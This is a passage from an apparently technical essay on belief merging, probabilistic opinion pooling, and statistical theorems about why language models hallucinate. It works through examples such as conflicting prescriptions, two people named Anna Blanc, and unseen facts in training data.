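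IC2 also makes a learner gullible, because it requires only that the sources be consistent, not that they be true. As with the vaccine experts, one false rule is enough to produce a false conclusion. If the rash is actually an allergic reaction, the two sets of notes are still consistent, so every operator that satisfies IC2 must produce the false conclusion that the patient has measles, which neither source stated.

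### Choosing the closest world

Many operators resolve conflicts by measuring how far each world is from each source. The Hamming distance between two worlds is the number of basic facts on which they differ. If a source allows several worlds, its distance from a given world is the distance from that world to the nearest one the source allows.

An operator then has to combine the distances. Summed Hamming distance adds them up and selects the worlds with the lowest total. The Gmin operator, which Everaere and colleagues introduced to belief merging in *Disjunctive Merging*, lists each world's distances from smallest to largest and compares the lists as a dictionary compares words. The first number decides, and later numbers only break ties. For the three prescriptions, with no constraint, the distances are as follows:

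| World | From 110 | From 101 | From 011 | Total | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 110 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0, 2, 2 |
| 101 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0, 2, 2 |
| 011 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0, 2, 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1, 1, 3 |
| 010 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1, 1, 3 |
| 001 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1, 1, 3 |
| 000 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2, 2, 2 |

Summed Hamming distance selects 111, so the patient gets all three drugs. Every doctor rejects this, so it is false if any of them is right. Gmin selects the doctors' three prescriptions and leaves open which is right. The merged result is only that the patient should take exactly two of the drugs, which every doctor already believed.

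Both operators satisfy IC0 to IC8, and would do so with any other distance. The nine postulates therefore neither require nor forbid a learner to assert something that every source denies. Adding up distances doesn't by itself lead to such an assertion. With a cruder distance, 0 if a source allows the world and 1 if it doesn't, each prescription has a total of 2 and 111 has a total of 3, so the sum also selects the prescriptions.

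### The same facts in a different notation

The Hamming result also depends on how we write the facts down. Suppose the patient's chart has a fourth entry, for whether the patient should take all three drugs, and the constraint requires it to be "yes" exactly when the other three are. This entry adds no information, but the doctors' worlds become 1100, 1010 and 0110, and the world with all three drugs becomes 1111.

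This last world now differs from each prescription in two places, the missing drug and the new entry, so its total rises from 3 to 6. Each prescription still has a total of 4, because the doctors all answer "no" to the new entry. Summed Hamming distance therefore selects the three prescriptions instead. Without the constraint, it would select 1110, with a total of 3, which would mean that the patient should take A, B and C but not all three.

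IC3 doesn't prevent this switch, because it covers rewording within a fixed set of basic facts, not changes to the set. In *Lost in Translation*, Marquis and Schwind study a stronger requirement that they call language independence, under which an operator's results must still hold after translation into different symbols.

Judgment aggregation has a similar weakness. The 2017 chapter by Everaere and colleagues illustrates it with four sources that hold the worlds 00, 01, 10 and 11. They vote on three statements: that *a* and *b* are both false, that only *b* is true, and that only *a* is true. Each statement loses by three votes to one, which leaves only the possibility that *a* and *b* are both true. The group therefore accepts this, although three of the four sources reject it. If the list also includes "*a* and *b*", it too loses by three to one, and the majority's judgments are inconsistent.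 Summed Hamming distance gives all four worlds a total of 4, so merging with it yields no conclusion, whichever statements are on the list. Merging thus removes the dependence on the choice of questions, but a distance that counts differences still depends on which facts are treated as basic.

### The disjunction postulate

Everaere and colleagues proposed a further postulate in 2010 to rule out mixtures like the three-drug treatment. Let ⋁*E* be the disjunction of the bases, which is true in every world that at least one source allows. The disjunction postulate says:

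If ⋁*E* ∧ *μ* is consistent, then Δμ(*E*) ⊨ ⋁*E*.

The symbol ⊨ means "entails", so the merged base may allow only worlds that at least one source allows, if the constraint permits at least one of those worlds.

The postulate is equivalent to a rule about unanimity, which requires the merged base to entail any statement that all the sources entail, under the same proviso. The rule implies the postulate because every source entails ⋁*E*. The postulate implies the rule because any statement that every source entails also follows from ⋁*E*, and therefore from a merged base that entails ⋁*E*. So if every source denies a statement, the merged base must deny it too, and a learner that satisfies the postulate can't assert a falsehood that every source denies.

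The merged result can still assert a falsehood that no source stated. In the measles case, both doctors' notes are consistent with the patient having a fever, a rash and measles, so the postulate does not rule out the false diagnosis.

Gmin satisfies the postulate whatever distance is used. A world that some source allows is at distance 0 from that source, so its sorted list starts with 0. A world that every source rejects has a list that starts with a larger number. Gmin compares the first numbers first, so it ranks the rejected world behind the allowed one.

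Another option is to keep summed Hamming distance and add "at least one source is right" to the constraint. This works in the prescription case, but in general the resulting operator no longer satisfies IC1, IC5 or IC6. IC1 fails when the original constraint excludes every source, because the new constraint is then contradictory. IC5 and IC6 can fail because they compare the results for different groups, and each group now has its own constraint.

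The proviso matters when the constraint excludes all three prescriptions, as it does if the pharmacy can supply only one drug for the patient. If that constraint is true, all three doctors were wrong. In either case, IC0 and IC1 require any operator to return a treatment that none of them prescribed, and the disjunction postulate doesn't apply.

### Staying compatible with every source

Another way to respect the sources is to require that the merged base be consistent with every source that is itself consistent with the constraint. Schwind and Marquis (2018) study this consensus condition in *On Consensus in Belief Merging* and prove that no operator satisfies it together with IC2 and IC6.

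The proof needs only two worlds. Suppose the constraint is that a patient has either flu or a cold. One doctor diagnoses flu and another a cold. The consensus condition requires the merged base for the two doctors to leave both diagnoses open. IC2 implies that the merged base for the second doctor alone is a cold.

Now a third doctor also diagnoses a cold. We can treat the original pair as one group and the third doctor as another. The results for both groups allow a cold, so IC6 requires the combined result to allow only a cold. But the first doctor still diagnoses flu, so the consensus condition requires the combined result to allow flu too.

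Schwind and Marquis regard IC2 as the more important of the two postulates, so they give up IC6. Two simple operators satisfy all the remaining postulates. Both return the conjunction when there is no conflict. When there is a conflict, the first returns only the constraint, and the second adds that at least one source is right, if the constraint permits that. Neither operator produces conclusions that the sources didn't already accept.

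Schwind and Marquis prove that this weakness affects every consensus operator that satisfies IC0 and IC8, not just those two. If a source is consistent with the constraint but contradicts some consistent group of the other sources, then the source and the constraint together already entail everything in the merged base, so the merger adds no information to them.

The paper illustrates the drawback with three travelers who need to find the Gare Saint-Lazare, a railway station in Paris. Alice believes the station is to the north and west of the center. Bob believes it is to the south and more than half an hour from the airport. Charlie believes it is to the north and within half an hour of the airport. Merging by summed Hamming distance gives Alice's view, which contradicts Bob's. The second simple operator gives a result that contradicts nobody, but the result doesn't even place the station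 in the west, which Alice believes and the others don't dispute.

Giving up IC8 as well makes better answers possible. A Pareto operator discards a world only if some other permitted world is at least as close to every source and closer to at least one. With Hamming distance, the result is that the station is in the west and isn't both in the south and within half an hour of the airport, so Bob and Charlie each learn that it is in the west. For each source, another operator merges the other sources' beliefs within the limits of that source's own, and then keeps what all the results have in common. One version of it adds that the station is either in the south or within half an hour of the airport, so Alice learns something too.

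In the prescription case, the Pareto operator keeps the three prescriptions and also 111, because switching from any of these four worlds to another moves further from at least one doctor's prescription. The result is that the patient should take at least two of the drugs. This is safer than prescribing all three, but the pharmacist still wouldn't know what to dispense.

Any consensus also has to remain compatible with the beliefs of mistaken sources. Bob is one of these, since the Gare Saint-Lazare is in the northwest of central Paris. This requirement may suit a group whose members are reluctant to change their minds, which is the situation Schwind and Marquis have in mind, but it is strange for a learner meant to find the station.

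### Unknown reliability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes belief merging as the study of "independent and equally reliable sources". Often we don't know how reliable the sources are. Liberatore (2022) argues in *Belief merging in absence of reliability information* that this doesn't justify treating them as equally reliable.

Liberatore considers three scenarios and two sources that rate how unlikely each one is, from 0 to 3. The first source rates scenarios A, B and C as 3, 1 and 0. The second rates them 0, 1 and 3. If the sources count equally, the totals are 3, 2 and 3, so B is the least unlikely and we accept any fact *x* that holds in B. Now suppose we learn that the first source is twice as reliable. Doubling its ratings changes the totals to 6, 3 and 3. B and C are now tied, so if *x* is false in C, we can no longer accept it, even though we know more about the sources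 than before. Liberatore concludes that assuming equal reliability had added information we never had.

The argument isn't decisive, because new information often makes a reasonable person less sure. A doctor can reasonably be confident of a diagnosis until an unexpected test result comes back. But Liberatore is right that accepting *x* depended on a judgment about the sources that nobody had made. If the second source were much more reliable than the first, the answer would be A.

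His solution is to consider every possible set of weights and accept only what follows under all of them. Applied to the prescriptions with summed Hamming distance, this gives the same answer as the Pareto operator. 111 has the lowest total, sometimes in a tie, unless one doctor outweighs the other two combined, in which case that doctor's prescription has the lowest total. The conclusion that holds under every set of weights is that the patient should take at least two of the drugs.

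Unlike summed distance, this approach doesn't guarantee that an opinion will prevail if enough sources repeat it. That guarantee can be a mistake, as Liberatore illustrates with the common but false belief that Napoleon was short. A single source that denies it may be more reliable than all the sources that repeat it, however many there are. He shows that the majority does eventually prevail if there is a fixed limit on how much more one source can count than another.

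### When to choose and when to mix

Liberatore also explains that the disjunction postulate makes sense when one source is completely reliable but we don't know which. In his example, a cardiologist, a pulmonologist and an allergist disagree about a patient. The cardiologist is probably right about everything, including the breathing problems, if the cause is a heart disease, and the allergist is if the cause is an allergy. To model this, he gives one source enough weight to overrule all the others combined, does the same for each source in turn, and keeps every world that ranks best in at least one case. The other sources can help choose among the worlds that the favored source allows, but they can't add any. With no constraint, the result satisfies the disjunction postulate. For the three prescriptions, the result consists of the prescriptions themselves.

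The postulate doesn't guarantee that the operator chooses the right source. If two doctors prescribe A and C and a third prescribes A and B, Gmin picks A and C because that world has two zeros in its list. If the third doctor is right, this answer is false, though two sources stated it. A more cautious operator would return the whole disjunction whenever the sources conflict. If one source is wholly right, the disjunction is true, but it may be too vague to use.

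The disjunction postulate is a bad idea when people want a compromise. Everaere and colleagues give the example of John and Mary, who want to spend the evening together. John wants sushi and then a movie, and Mary wants risotto and then the theater. They might both be content with sushi and the theater, but the postulate excludes this plan because neither proposed it.

Konieczny and Pino Pérez describe a harder negotiation among four co-owners of an apartment building, who may build a swimming pool, a tennis court and a parking lot. Building two or more of these will raise the rent. Two owners want all three and don't care about the rent. The third wants nothing built and no increase. The fourth wants the tennis court and the parking lot without an increase, which is impossible. If the owners' wishes are merged by minimizing the summed Hamming distance, everything is built and the rent rises.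 Another operator, Gmax, ranks outcomes first by their largest distance from any owner's wishes. The result is either the tennis court or the parking lot, with no increase, which none of the owners asked for. This result can't be false, because it combines wishes, but if the sources had stated beliefs instead, the merged result would be a claim that every source denies.

Even with beliefs, the truth can be something that every source rejects, because the sources' errors can cancel out. If each doctor has wrongly left out one drug, the right treatment is all three, and the disjunction postulate rules it out. *Belief Merging Operators as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2020) treats each source as a noisy signal of the true world and identifies the distance-based operators that give the best guess under two kinds of noise. Suppose the doctors judge each drug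 independently, with the same probability, above one-half, of being right. Of their nine judgments, three must be wrong if the truth is 111, and four if it is one of the prescriptions. Fewer errors are more likely, so 111 is the best single guess, and minimizing the summed Hamming distance selects it.

Such a guess can become very reliable with enough sources. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, in *The Epistemic View of Belief Merging*, prove that merging the beliefs of reliable agents identifies the true world in the limit, as the number of agents grows. With only three doctors, each right about each drug 70% of the time, and the same assumptions as for the damages panel, the probability of 111 is again only about 34%. It is still more than twice as likely as any one of the prescriptions, each of which has a probability of about 15%. The weaker conclusion that the patient should take at least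 two of the drugs has a probability of about 78%.

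## Averaging sources that describe different people: probabilities and next-word prediction

Two sources on the web may seem to disagree only because they use the same name for different people. Suppose one source describes an Anna Blanc who was born in Lyon and is a physicist, and another describes a different Anna Blanc, who was born in Turin and is a chemist. Both sources are right, whereas the three doctors disagree about one patient, so at most one of their prescriptions can be right. A vote or a merging operator would treat the two women as one person and produce a single description of her. Next-word training instead pushes a language model toward an average of the two sources' probabilities.

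### Why next-word training leads to an average

Training penalizes a model for each word by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that word. The penalty is 0.69 for a word the model gave a probability of 50%, and 4.61 for one it gave 1%. The probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its words, so the penalties add up to the negative logarithm of the document's probability.

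Let *p*(*d*) be the share of training documents that read exactly *d*, and let *q*(*d*) be the probability the model gives to *d*. The average penalty per document is −Σ *p*(*d*) log *q*(*d*). It exceeds its lowest possible value by Σ *p*(*d*) log(*p*(*d*)/*q*(*d*)), which is never negative and is zero only when *q* equals *p*. A model therefore scores best when it reproduces the frequencies of its training text. Wagner and Abend (2026) call such a model an ideal estimator in *Express Your Doubts*.

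Suppose source *i* supplies a share *w*ᵢ of the documents and writes *d* with probability *P*ᵢ(*d*). Then *p*(*d*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*P*ᵢ(*d*), which is linear pooling. The weights depend on how much each source wrote, not on how reliable it is. A real model only approximates this average, because its network is finite and it must assign probabilities to documents it has never seen.

An exact average never produces a document that every source gives probability zero, since an average of zeros is zero. If our two sources each supply half the text about Anna Blanc, the average produces each correct biography half the time and never produces a biography of a chemist born in Lyon.

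This works even though the model writes one word at a time. The average probability of the next word is Σ *w*ᵢ(*s*) *P*ᵢ(next word | *s*), where *s* is the text so far and the weight *w*ᵢ(*s*) is proportional to *w*ᵢ*P*ᵢ(*s*). Before the birthplace appears, both sources have a weight of one-half. Once the model writes "Lyon", the second source's weight falls to zero because that source gives "Lyon" a probability of zero, and the word "physicist" then has a probability of 1.

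This protection applies only within a single document. If someone asks for Anna Blanc's birthplace in one conversation and her profession in another, nothing in the second conversation shows which woman the first answer described. Each answer is true of one Anna Blanc, but half the time the two answers describe different women.

### Mixed biographies

A learner that tracks only how often each fact appears makes this mistake within a single document. Half the text gives Anna Blanc's birthplace as Lyon and half as Turin, and half describes her as a physicist and half as a chemist. The learner has picked up these frequencies but not which birthplace goes with which profession, so it writes all four combinations equally often, and two of them mix facts about different people. The network that Zucchet and colleagues trained went through a similar stage, when it had learned how common each answer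 was but had not yet linked the answers to names.

The problem gets worse as biographies include more attributes. With *k* attributes, the chance that they all come from the first source is 2^(−*k*), and the chance that they all come from the second is the same. The share of mixed biographies is therefore 1 − 2^(1−*k*), which is one-half for two attributes, three-quarters for three and about 97% for six. If one woman is better known and accounts for 90% of the text, the share falls to 18% for two attributes but is still 47% for six.

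The damages panel could reach a false conclusion only if someone was wrong about a premise, but here both sources are entirely right. Yet the mixed biography describes neither woman and contradicts each source's account of its own subject. The learner produces it because it has lost the context that tells the two women apart.

### The likeliest answer to every question

People usually want a model's best answer rather than a random draw from its training text. Wagner and Abend treat giving the best answer as a different task from matching a distribution. For a single question, choosing the most likely answer minimizes the chance of error.

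When several questions are connected, averaging can lead to a combination of answers that no source allows. Suppose we give equal weight to the three prescriptions, 110, 101 and 011. Drugs A, B and C each have a 2/3 probability of being prescribed, but the probability that the patient should take all three is zero. A learner that gives the likeliest answer to each question separately will answer yes three times, which is the same treatment we got by minimizing summed Hamming distance. Drawing each answer independently from its own probabilities also fails five times out of nine, by producing a combination that no doctor prescribed.

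Grading each question separately even rewards the mistake. Answering yes to all three questions gets exactly two right, whichever doctor is right, but always gets the treatment as a whole wrong. Copying one doctor's prescription gets all three right a third of the time and only one right otherwise, for a lower average of 1⅔.

This is the lottery paradox with three tickets. Exactly one drug is missing from the right prescription, so "the patient should take A" corresponds to "ticket A will lose". The 100-ticket lottery corresponds to 100 sources that each deny a different one of 100 statements.

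*The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox* (Douven and Romeijn, 2007) shows how little we can achieve with a cleverer rule, such as accepting a probable statement unless other probable statements together count against it. The paper starts from a theorem by Douven and the philosopher Timothy Williamson about a finite set of equally likely worlds. The theorem covers "structural" rules, which depend only on formal features such as logic and probability. If a structural rule accepts a statement, it must also accept any statement we can get from it by swapping worlds. According to the theorem, a structural rule accepts a contradiction if it accepts even one statement with a probability below 1 and also accepts every conjunction of statements it accepts.

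The three prescriptions illustrate the proof. Suppose the rule accepts A, which is true in 110 and 101 and false in 011. Swapping 110 with 011 gives a statement that is true in 011 and 101, which is C. Swapping 101 with 011 gives B. The rule must therefore accept A, B and C, but they are not all true in any of the three worlds. The general proof swaps a world where the accepted statement is false with each world where it is true. In every world, at least one accepted statement is then false.

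Douven and Romeijn then replace the worlds with voters, so that a statement's probability becomes its share of the vote. Suppose every two voters disagree about some statement, and the list of statements includes every combination of the statements on which voters differ. Then a structural rule whose results are consistent and closed under conjunction can accept only statements that every voter accepts. Unlike the List–Pettit theorem, this theorem also covers rules that use all the votes together.

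In the doctors example, A, B and C can all be true together (world 111), but every doctor denies that they are.

The theorem doesn't apply to a rule that uses the content of the statements or the order in which it considers them. The philosopher Gilbert Harman proposed accepting statements one at a time and treating each accepted statement as certain when judging the next. A language model that answers several questions in one document does something similar, because each answer changes the probabilities of later words. If a model that reproduces the average exactly answers yes to A, the probabilities of B and C fall to one-half. If it then answers yes to B, the probability of C falls to zero, leaving the first doctor's prescription. If the questions come in the reverse order and the model again answers yes to the first two, it leaves out A instead. Critics of Harman's proposal object to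 this dependence on order. In *The Sequential Lottery Paradox*, Douven argues that the proposal also leads to a new paradox when combined with the principle that high probability is enough for acceptance.

### What averaging and multiplying preserve

Statisticians studied how to combine experts' probabilities long before language models existed. Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, reviewed the early work, and Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, survey the field more recently. The main alternative to the linear average is geometric pooling, which multiplies the sources' probabilities for each world after raising each to the power of that source's weight. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

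*P*(world) = *c* · *P*₁(world)^*w*₁ · … · *P*ₙ(world)^*w*ₙ

Here the weights add up to 1, and *c* is the rescaling factor.

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, report that with more than two possible worlds, only linear pooling (weighted averaging) meets two conditions. The pooled probability of a statement must depend only on the sources' probabilities for that statement, and if all the sources hold the same opinions, the pool must adopt them. Similar conditions on yes-or-no verdicts led to contradictions or dictatorship, but with probabilities they allow a consistent compromise. In the contract case, averaging gives probabilities of 2/3 for the contract, 2/3 for the breach and 1/3 for liability, which are consistent. The contradiction returns only if the court rounds each number to yes or no.

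Linear pooling must also give a source the same weight on every topic. If we relied entirely on the first source for the probability that Anna Blanc was born in Lyon, and entirely on the second for Turin, the two probabilities would add up to 200%. Pooling the basic statements first and letting them constrain the rest is more flexible, but *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* (Dietrich and List, 2014) shows that this too leads to linear pooling under a variety of assumptions.

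A linear pool gives a world probability zero only if every source with any weight does, whereas a geometric pool does so if even one of them does. The two sources on Anna Blanc rule out each other's biographies and both mixed ones, so pooling them geometrically leaves no biography possible. For this reason, Dietrich and List define geometric pooling only for sources that give every world some probability.

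Suppose each source gives only 99% probability to its version of each attribute, and treats the two attributes as independent. Each source then gives the mixed biographies a combined probability of about 2%, and so does the linear average. The geometric pool gives them 50%, because the sources' opposite probabilities cancel out on each attribute, making all four combinations equally likely. Geometric pooling can therefore make a mixture likely even when every source gives it a very low probability.

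In this example, the attributes are independent in each source but not in the linear average. Learning that Anna Blanc was born in Lyon raises the probability that she is a physicist from 50% to 98%. This loss of independence, a common objection to linear pooling, keeps the biographies separate here. The geometric pool keeps the attributes independent here and mixes the biographies. Dietrich and List note that geometric pooling doesn't preserve independence in general either, and they doubt that a pool should preserve merely accidental independence.

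Geometric pooling has the advantage of giving the same result whether we update the sources on new information before or after pooling them. The two forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% and 40%. If they then see a barometer reading that is twice as likely before rain as before dry weather, updating each forecast and then averaging gives 73%, while averaging first and then updating gives 75%. Geometric pooling gives 77% in either order.

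Updating the linear average after each word is the same as shifting weight toward the sources that predicted that word well, which is how an exact average keeps to one biography. A language model can mix biographies if it instead averages the sources' predictions at each word with fixed weights. It would then still give "chemist" a probability of one-half after writing "Lyon".

Which method is best depends on where the sources' opinions come from. Dietrich and List argue that geometric pooling suits people who interpret the same information differently. If each person has separate private information, they recommend multiplicative pooling, which multiplies the probabilities without first shrinking them by weights. Suppose each of the three doctors is 99% sure of each decision to include or leave out a drug:

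| | Exactly two drugs | All three drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Each doctor alone | 97% | 1% |
| Linear pooling | 97% | 1% |
| Geometric pooling | 36% | 56% |
| Multiplicative pooling | 3% | 97% |

If the doctors separately examined the same patient and made independent errors, and we have no other information, the last row is correct. The patient probably needs all three drugs, even though every doctor thinks this very unlikely. But if the doctors wrote about three patients who share a name, nobody should take all three drugs, and the linear average is the right summary of the records. Next-word training favors the linear average in both cases, because its penalty depends only on how often each document occurs.

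### Impossibility theorems about the parts of a network

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, studies a different kind of combination. The opinions come from parts of the model itself, such as attention heads, which draw information from earlier words. The paper treats these parts as bidders in an auction over the answer and considers four desirable properties:

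- Truthfulness: no part gains by misreporting what it knows, whatever the other parts report.
- Information conservation: the charges and credits for the parts' contributions add up to zero.
- Participation: a part with relevant knowledge never loses by taking part.
- Optimality: the answer is the best one that the available knowledge supports.

Karpowicz's first theorem is that no mechanism can have all four properties if the parts "contest" a relevant fact. In the simplest model, parts contest a fact if they all hold it, even if they agree about it. A known result in economics fixes the form of the charges in any truthful and optimal mechanism of this kind. With two parts, the charges can balance only if the total credit owed is a sum of two amounts, each depending on just one part's report. Suppose the credit is 1 whenever at least one part reveals the shared fact. If the second part reveals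 it, that adds 1 when the first part doesn't reveal it and nothing when it does, so the credit can't be written as such a sum. If the parts hold different facts worth 1 each, the credits add up and the charges can balance.

The proof doesn't use the participation condition. Karpowicz also gives two cases where the theorem doesn't apply. The charges can balance if honesty only has to be the best strategy on average, or if one of the available answers expresses the whole relevant truth. A larger problem is that the auction may not resemble anything in a real network. The paper offers toy examples and leaves experimental tests to later work.

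The second theorem covers parts that each forecast the next word and combine their forecasts by linear pooling. It applies when the parts disagree about the probability of the word that actually occurs. Suppose two parts with equal weight give that word 80% and 20%. Their average penalty is 0.92, but the pooled forecast of 50% has a penalty of 0.69. Karpowicz treats the difference of 0.22 as confidence that the parts did not supply. However, the pooled forecast is less confident about the word than the first part's forecast was.

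The third theorem applies to a simplified transformer, the network design behind most language models. Each part gives every possible next word a score, and the network adds the scores. It then takes the exponential of each word's total and divides by the sum of these exponentials, *Z*, to get probabilities. Adding scores amounts to multiplying the parts' probabilities, so this is a form of multiplicative pooling. If *Z*₁ to *Z*ₘ are the sums that the *m* parts would have on their own, the log-sum-exp gap is

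Γ = log *Z*₁ + … + log *Z*ₘ − log *Z*

This gap is positive whenever there are at least two parts and two possible words, even without disagreement, because multiplying out *Z*₁ · … · *Z*ₘ gives every term in *Z* plus other positive terms.

In the paper's example, a tiny network with a vocabulary of six items continues "The quick brown". One head gives "fox" a score of 1.5 and everything else 0, so its sum of exponentiated scores is *e*^1.5 + 5, or 9.48. Another gives "dog" a score of 0.6 and everything else 0, so its sum is 6.82. Adding the two heads' scores before exponentiating gives a sum of 10.30. Using the natural logarithms of these sums, the gap for the two heads is 2.25 + 1.92 − 2.33 = 1.84.

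This number does not measure overconfidence in the everyday sense, since the combination gives "fox" 43%, less than the 47% the first head gives it alone. Two heads that scored every item 0, and so gave every item the same probability, would still have a gap of log 6, or 1.79. Counting the two heads as a single part would remove the gap without changing the output. Karpowicz acknowledges that the gap depends on how we divide the network, and separates it into a disagreement term and a floor that remains even when the parts agree. When the example includes all four parts of the network, the gap is 5.563, of which disagreement accounts for only 0.295.

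The theorems establish excess confidence under a chosen system of accounting. The paper states explicitly that they do not show that any answer must be false. A network's answer can be correct even when its confidence is excessive, as in the example, where its top choice, "fox", is right.

The third theorem also does not show that transformers multiply the probabilities from their sources. Heads do not correspond to individual documents, and training penalizes only the network's final output, so the heads can learn scores that together approximate a linear average of the documents' probabilities.

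### Whether word probabilities express beliefs

In the lottery paradox and the pooling theorems, probabilities represent opinions about the world. Wagner and Abend argue that a language model's word probabilities usually don't. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model meant to continue text should match how often writers mention heads, which may be more or less than 60%. A model meant to predict the next toss correctly as often as possible should always answer "heads". A model meant to report the odds should give 60%. Each model is correct for its task, but they assign different probabilities to the word "heads".

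The frequencies also depend on what writers choose to mention. Wagner and Abend cite research that found language models biased toward describing bananas as green, probably because people seldom write that a banana is yellow. In later training, when developers reward a model for good answers, the reward alone pushes the model to put all its probability on the best answer, however uncertain the facts are.

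In the case of Anna Blanc, a probability of 50% for "Lyon" reflects how much of the text is about each woman. It does not represent uncertainty about a single person's birthplace, since each source states without qualification where its own subject was born.

A reader usually sees only the answer and will take it as a claim about the world, whatever the probabilities behind it mean. Wagner and Abend recommend that models state probabilities in their answers. A model could report that each drug has a probability of 2/3 and that no doctor prescribed all three, or that two people are called Anna Blanc. Such answers would avoid the forced choices that cause trouble in the lottery paradox. But the stated probabilities may not be consistent with one another, so someone still has to check them.

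## Facts seen once in training: errors forced on a learner that saw only truths

A model that matched the frequencies of true text exactly would never write a false document. But a real learner is trained on only a sample of what people write, and it must assign probabilities to statements outside the sample, some of them true and most of them false. Several theorems in learning theory show that this can make errors unavoidable even when everything in the sample is true.

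### What Alexa Wilkins had for lunch

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, study facts such as what and where a woman called Alexa Wilkins ate last Tuesday. They call such facts arbitrary because no rule connects them. A learner can work out that 572 is less than 120,523 without having read it, but it can't infer from other people's lunches whether Alexa Wilkins had the tuna sandwich.

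Kalai and Vempala's setting favors the learner. Every training document is true and states at most one arbitrary fact. The documents are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the world doesn't change, and nobody misleads the model with a strange prompt. They also assume that false claims far outnumber true ones and that, after training, all claims missing from the documents are equally likely to be true. Another version of the theorem relaxes this last assumption because people have habits. If many people eat the same lunch every day, a learner can pick up the pattern and make fewer errors.

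A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to the claims a model produces. A model is calibrated if, for every probability *z*, the claims it produces with probability *z* have an average frequency of *z* in the distribution that the training documents came from. Miscalibration, which ranges from 0 to 1, is half the sum, over all claims, of the gap between the model's probability for a claim and the average frequency of all claims with that same probability. Like the word probabilities that Wagner and Abend discuss, these frequencies measure how often people write something, not how likely it is to be true.

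Let *M* be the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of documents *n*. Let *C* be the model's miscalibration, and let *r* be an upper limit on the ratio of true claims to false ones. Kalai and Vempala prove that for any learning algorithm, with probability at least 1 − *ε*, the share of false claims in the model's output is at least

*M* − *C* − 3*r*/*ε* − √(6 ln(6/*ε*)/*n*)

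Suppose a million documents each report one lunch, and half of them report a lunch that no other document mentions. Suppose also that there are at least a million false claims for every true one. For the bound to hold with 99% probability, *ε* is 0.01, so the third term is 0.03 percentage points and the last is 0.62. A perfectly calibrated model therefore produces false claims at least 49.3% of the time. With a miscalibration of 0.1, the bound falls to 39.3%.

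### Why facts seen once matter

The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. Suppose we put *n* + 1 documents in random order and want the probability that the last one states a fact that none of the others does. Every document is equally likely to be last, so this probability is the expected share of documents whose fact appears exactly once. If ten documents state the facts A, A, A, B, B, C, C, D, E and F, three facts appear once, so we expect about 30% of further documents to state something new. In the lunch example, about half of further true documents would report a lunch that the learner hasn't seen.

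A calibrated model must devote about half its output to unseen claims, because the lunches missing from its training data together make up half of true text. It can't tell which unseen claims are true, and nearly all of them are false, so nearly all of that output is false too. The errors are among these unseen claims. The model may perfectly remember the facts that appeared once, which only indicate how much remains unseen.

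The theorem covers every learning algorithm, but it guarantees errors only for models that are close to calibrated. A model that only repeats its training documents never errs. In the lunch example, its miscalibration is about 0.5, which reduces the lower bound to zero. Kalai and Vempala state that hallucination is not inevitable, and they note that developers already reduce it after next-word training, though this worsens calibration. The theorem also gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear many times. Models have often invented titles of books and articles, yet most real titles appear on several web pages, so these errors may have another cause, such as a network's limited capacity.

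The errors in the lunch example come from missing data, not from combining sources. The bound would be the same if one diarist had written all million documents. An invented lunch will often join a name from one document to a dish from another, but the theorem doesn't depend on how the model produces its claims. Combining the documents better wouldn't help, because none of them records what Alexa Wilkins ate. With the two women called Anna Blanc, by contrast, the sources contain every fact the learner needs, and it errs only by attaching facts to the wrong woman. If new sources independently report the same lunches, they can even reduce the errors that Kalai and Vempala describe, because fewer facts appear only once and less remains unseen.

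### From recognizing valid statements to producing them

Kalai and Vempala later generalized the argument with two colleagues in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, then revised the paper for *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They show that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognizing them.

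Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors chosen at random. To sort them, we call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. If all the training text is valid, then

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

The error rate is the probability that the model writes something false, and |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, *δ*, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It compares the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold with their frequency in true text. Training tends to keep *δ* small, because if the model gave these statements too much or too little probability overall, rescaling their probabilities by a common factor would reduce its training penalty.

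The proof considers both ways of sorting a statement wrongly. If an error is above the threshold, the model produces it with a probability of more than 1/|*E*|, while it makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the sorting error. If valid statements are below the threshold, calibration requires the model to give everything below the threshold about as much probability as those valid statements have in true text. Those valid statements can receive at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that probability, because each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, and the rest goes to errors.

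Suppose a model has no information about somebody's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 possible errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls below it, so the model sorts them all as invalid and *δ* is zero. Only the true date is sorted wrongly, but it makes up half the test, so the sorting error is 1/2. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

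For birthdays and other arbitrary questions, Kalai and colleagues also prove a bound based on facts seen once, and they allow "I don't know" as a valid answer. Kalai and Vempala's original bound is useless for birthdays at 99% probability, because there are 364 false dates for every true one and the bound subtracts 82 percentage points for the term 3*r*/*ε* alone. The newer bound subtracts much less when there is enough data. If 20% of 100 million training examples answer a question that no other example answers, then with 99% probability any calibrated model gets at least about 18% of questions wrong. The bound can't be much higher, because Kalai and colleagues also describe an efficient algorithm that produces a calibrated model with an error rate of at most about 20.1%. They report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the link between hallucination, facts seen once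 and calibration.

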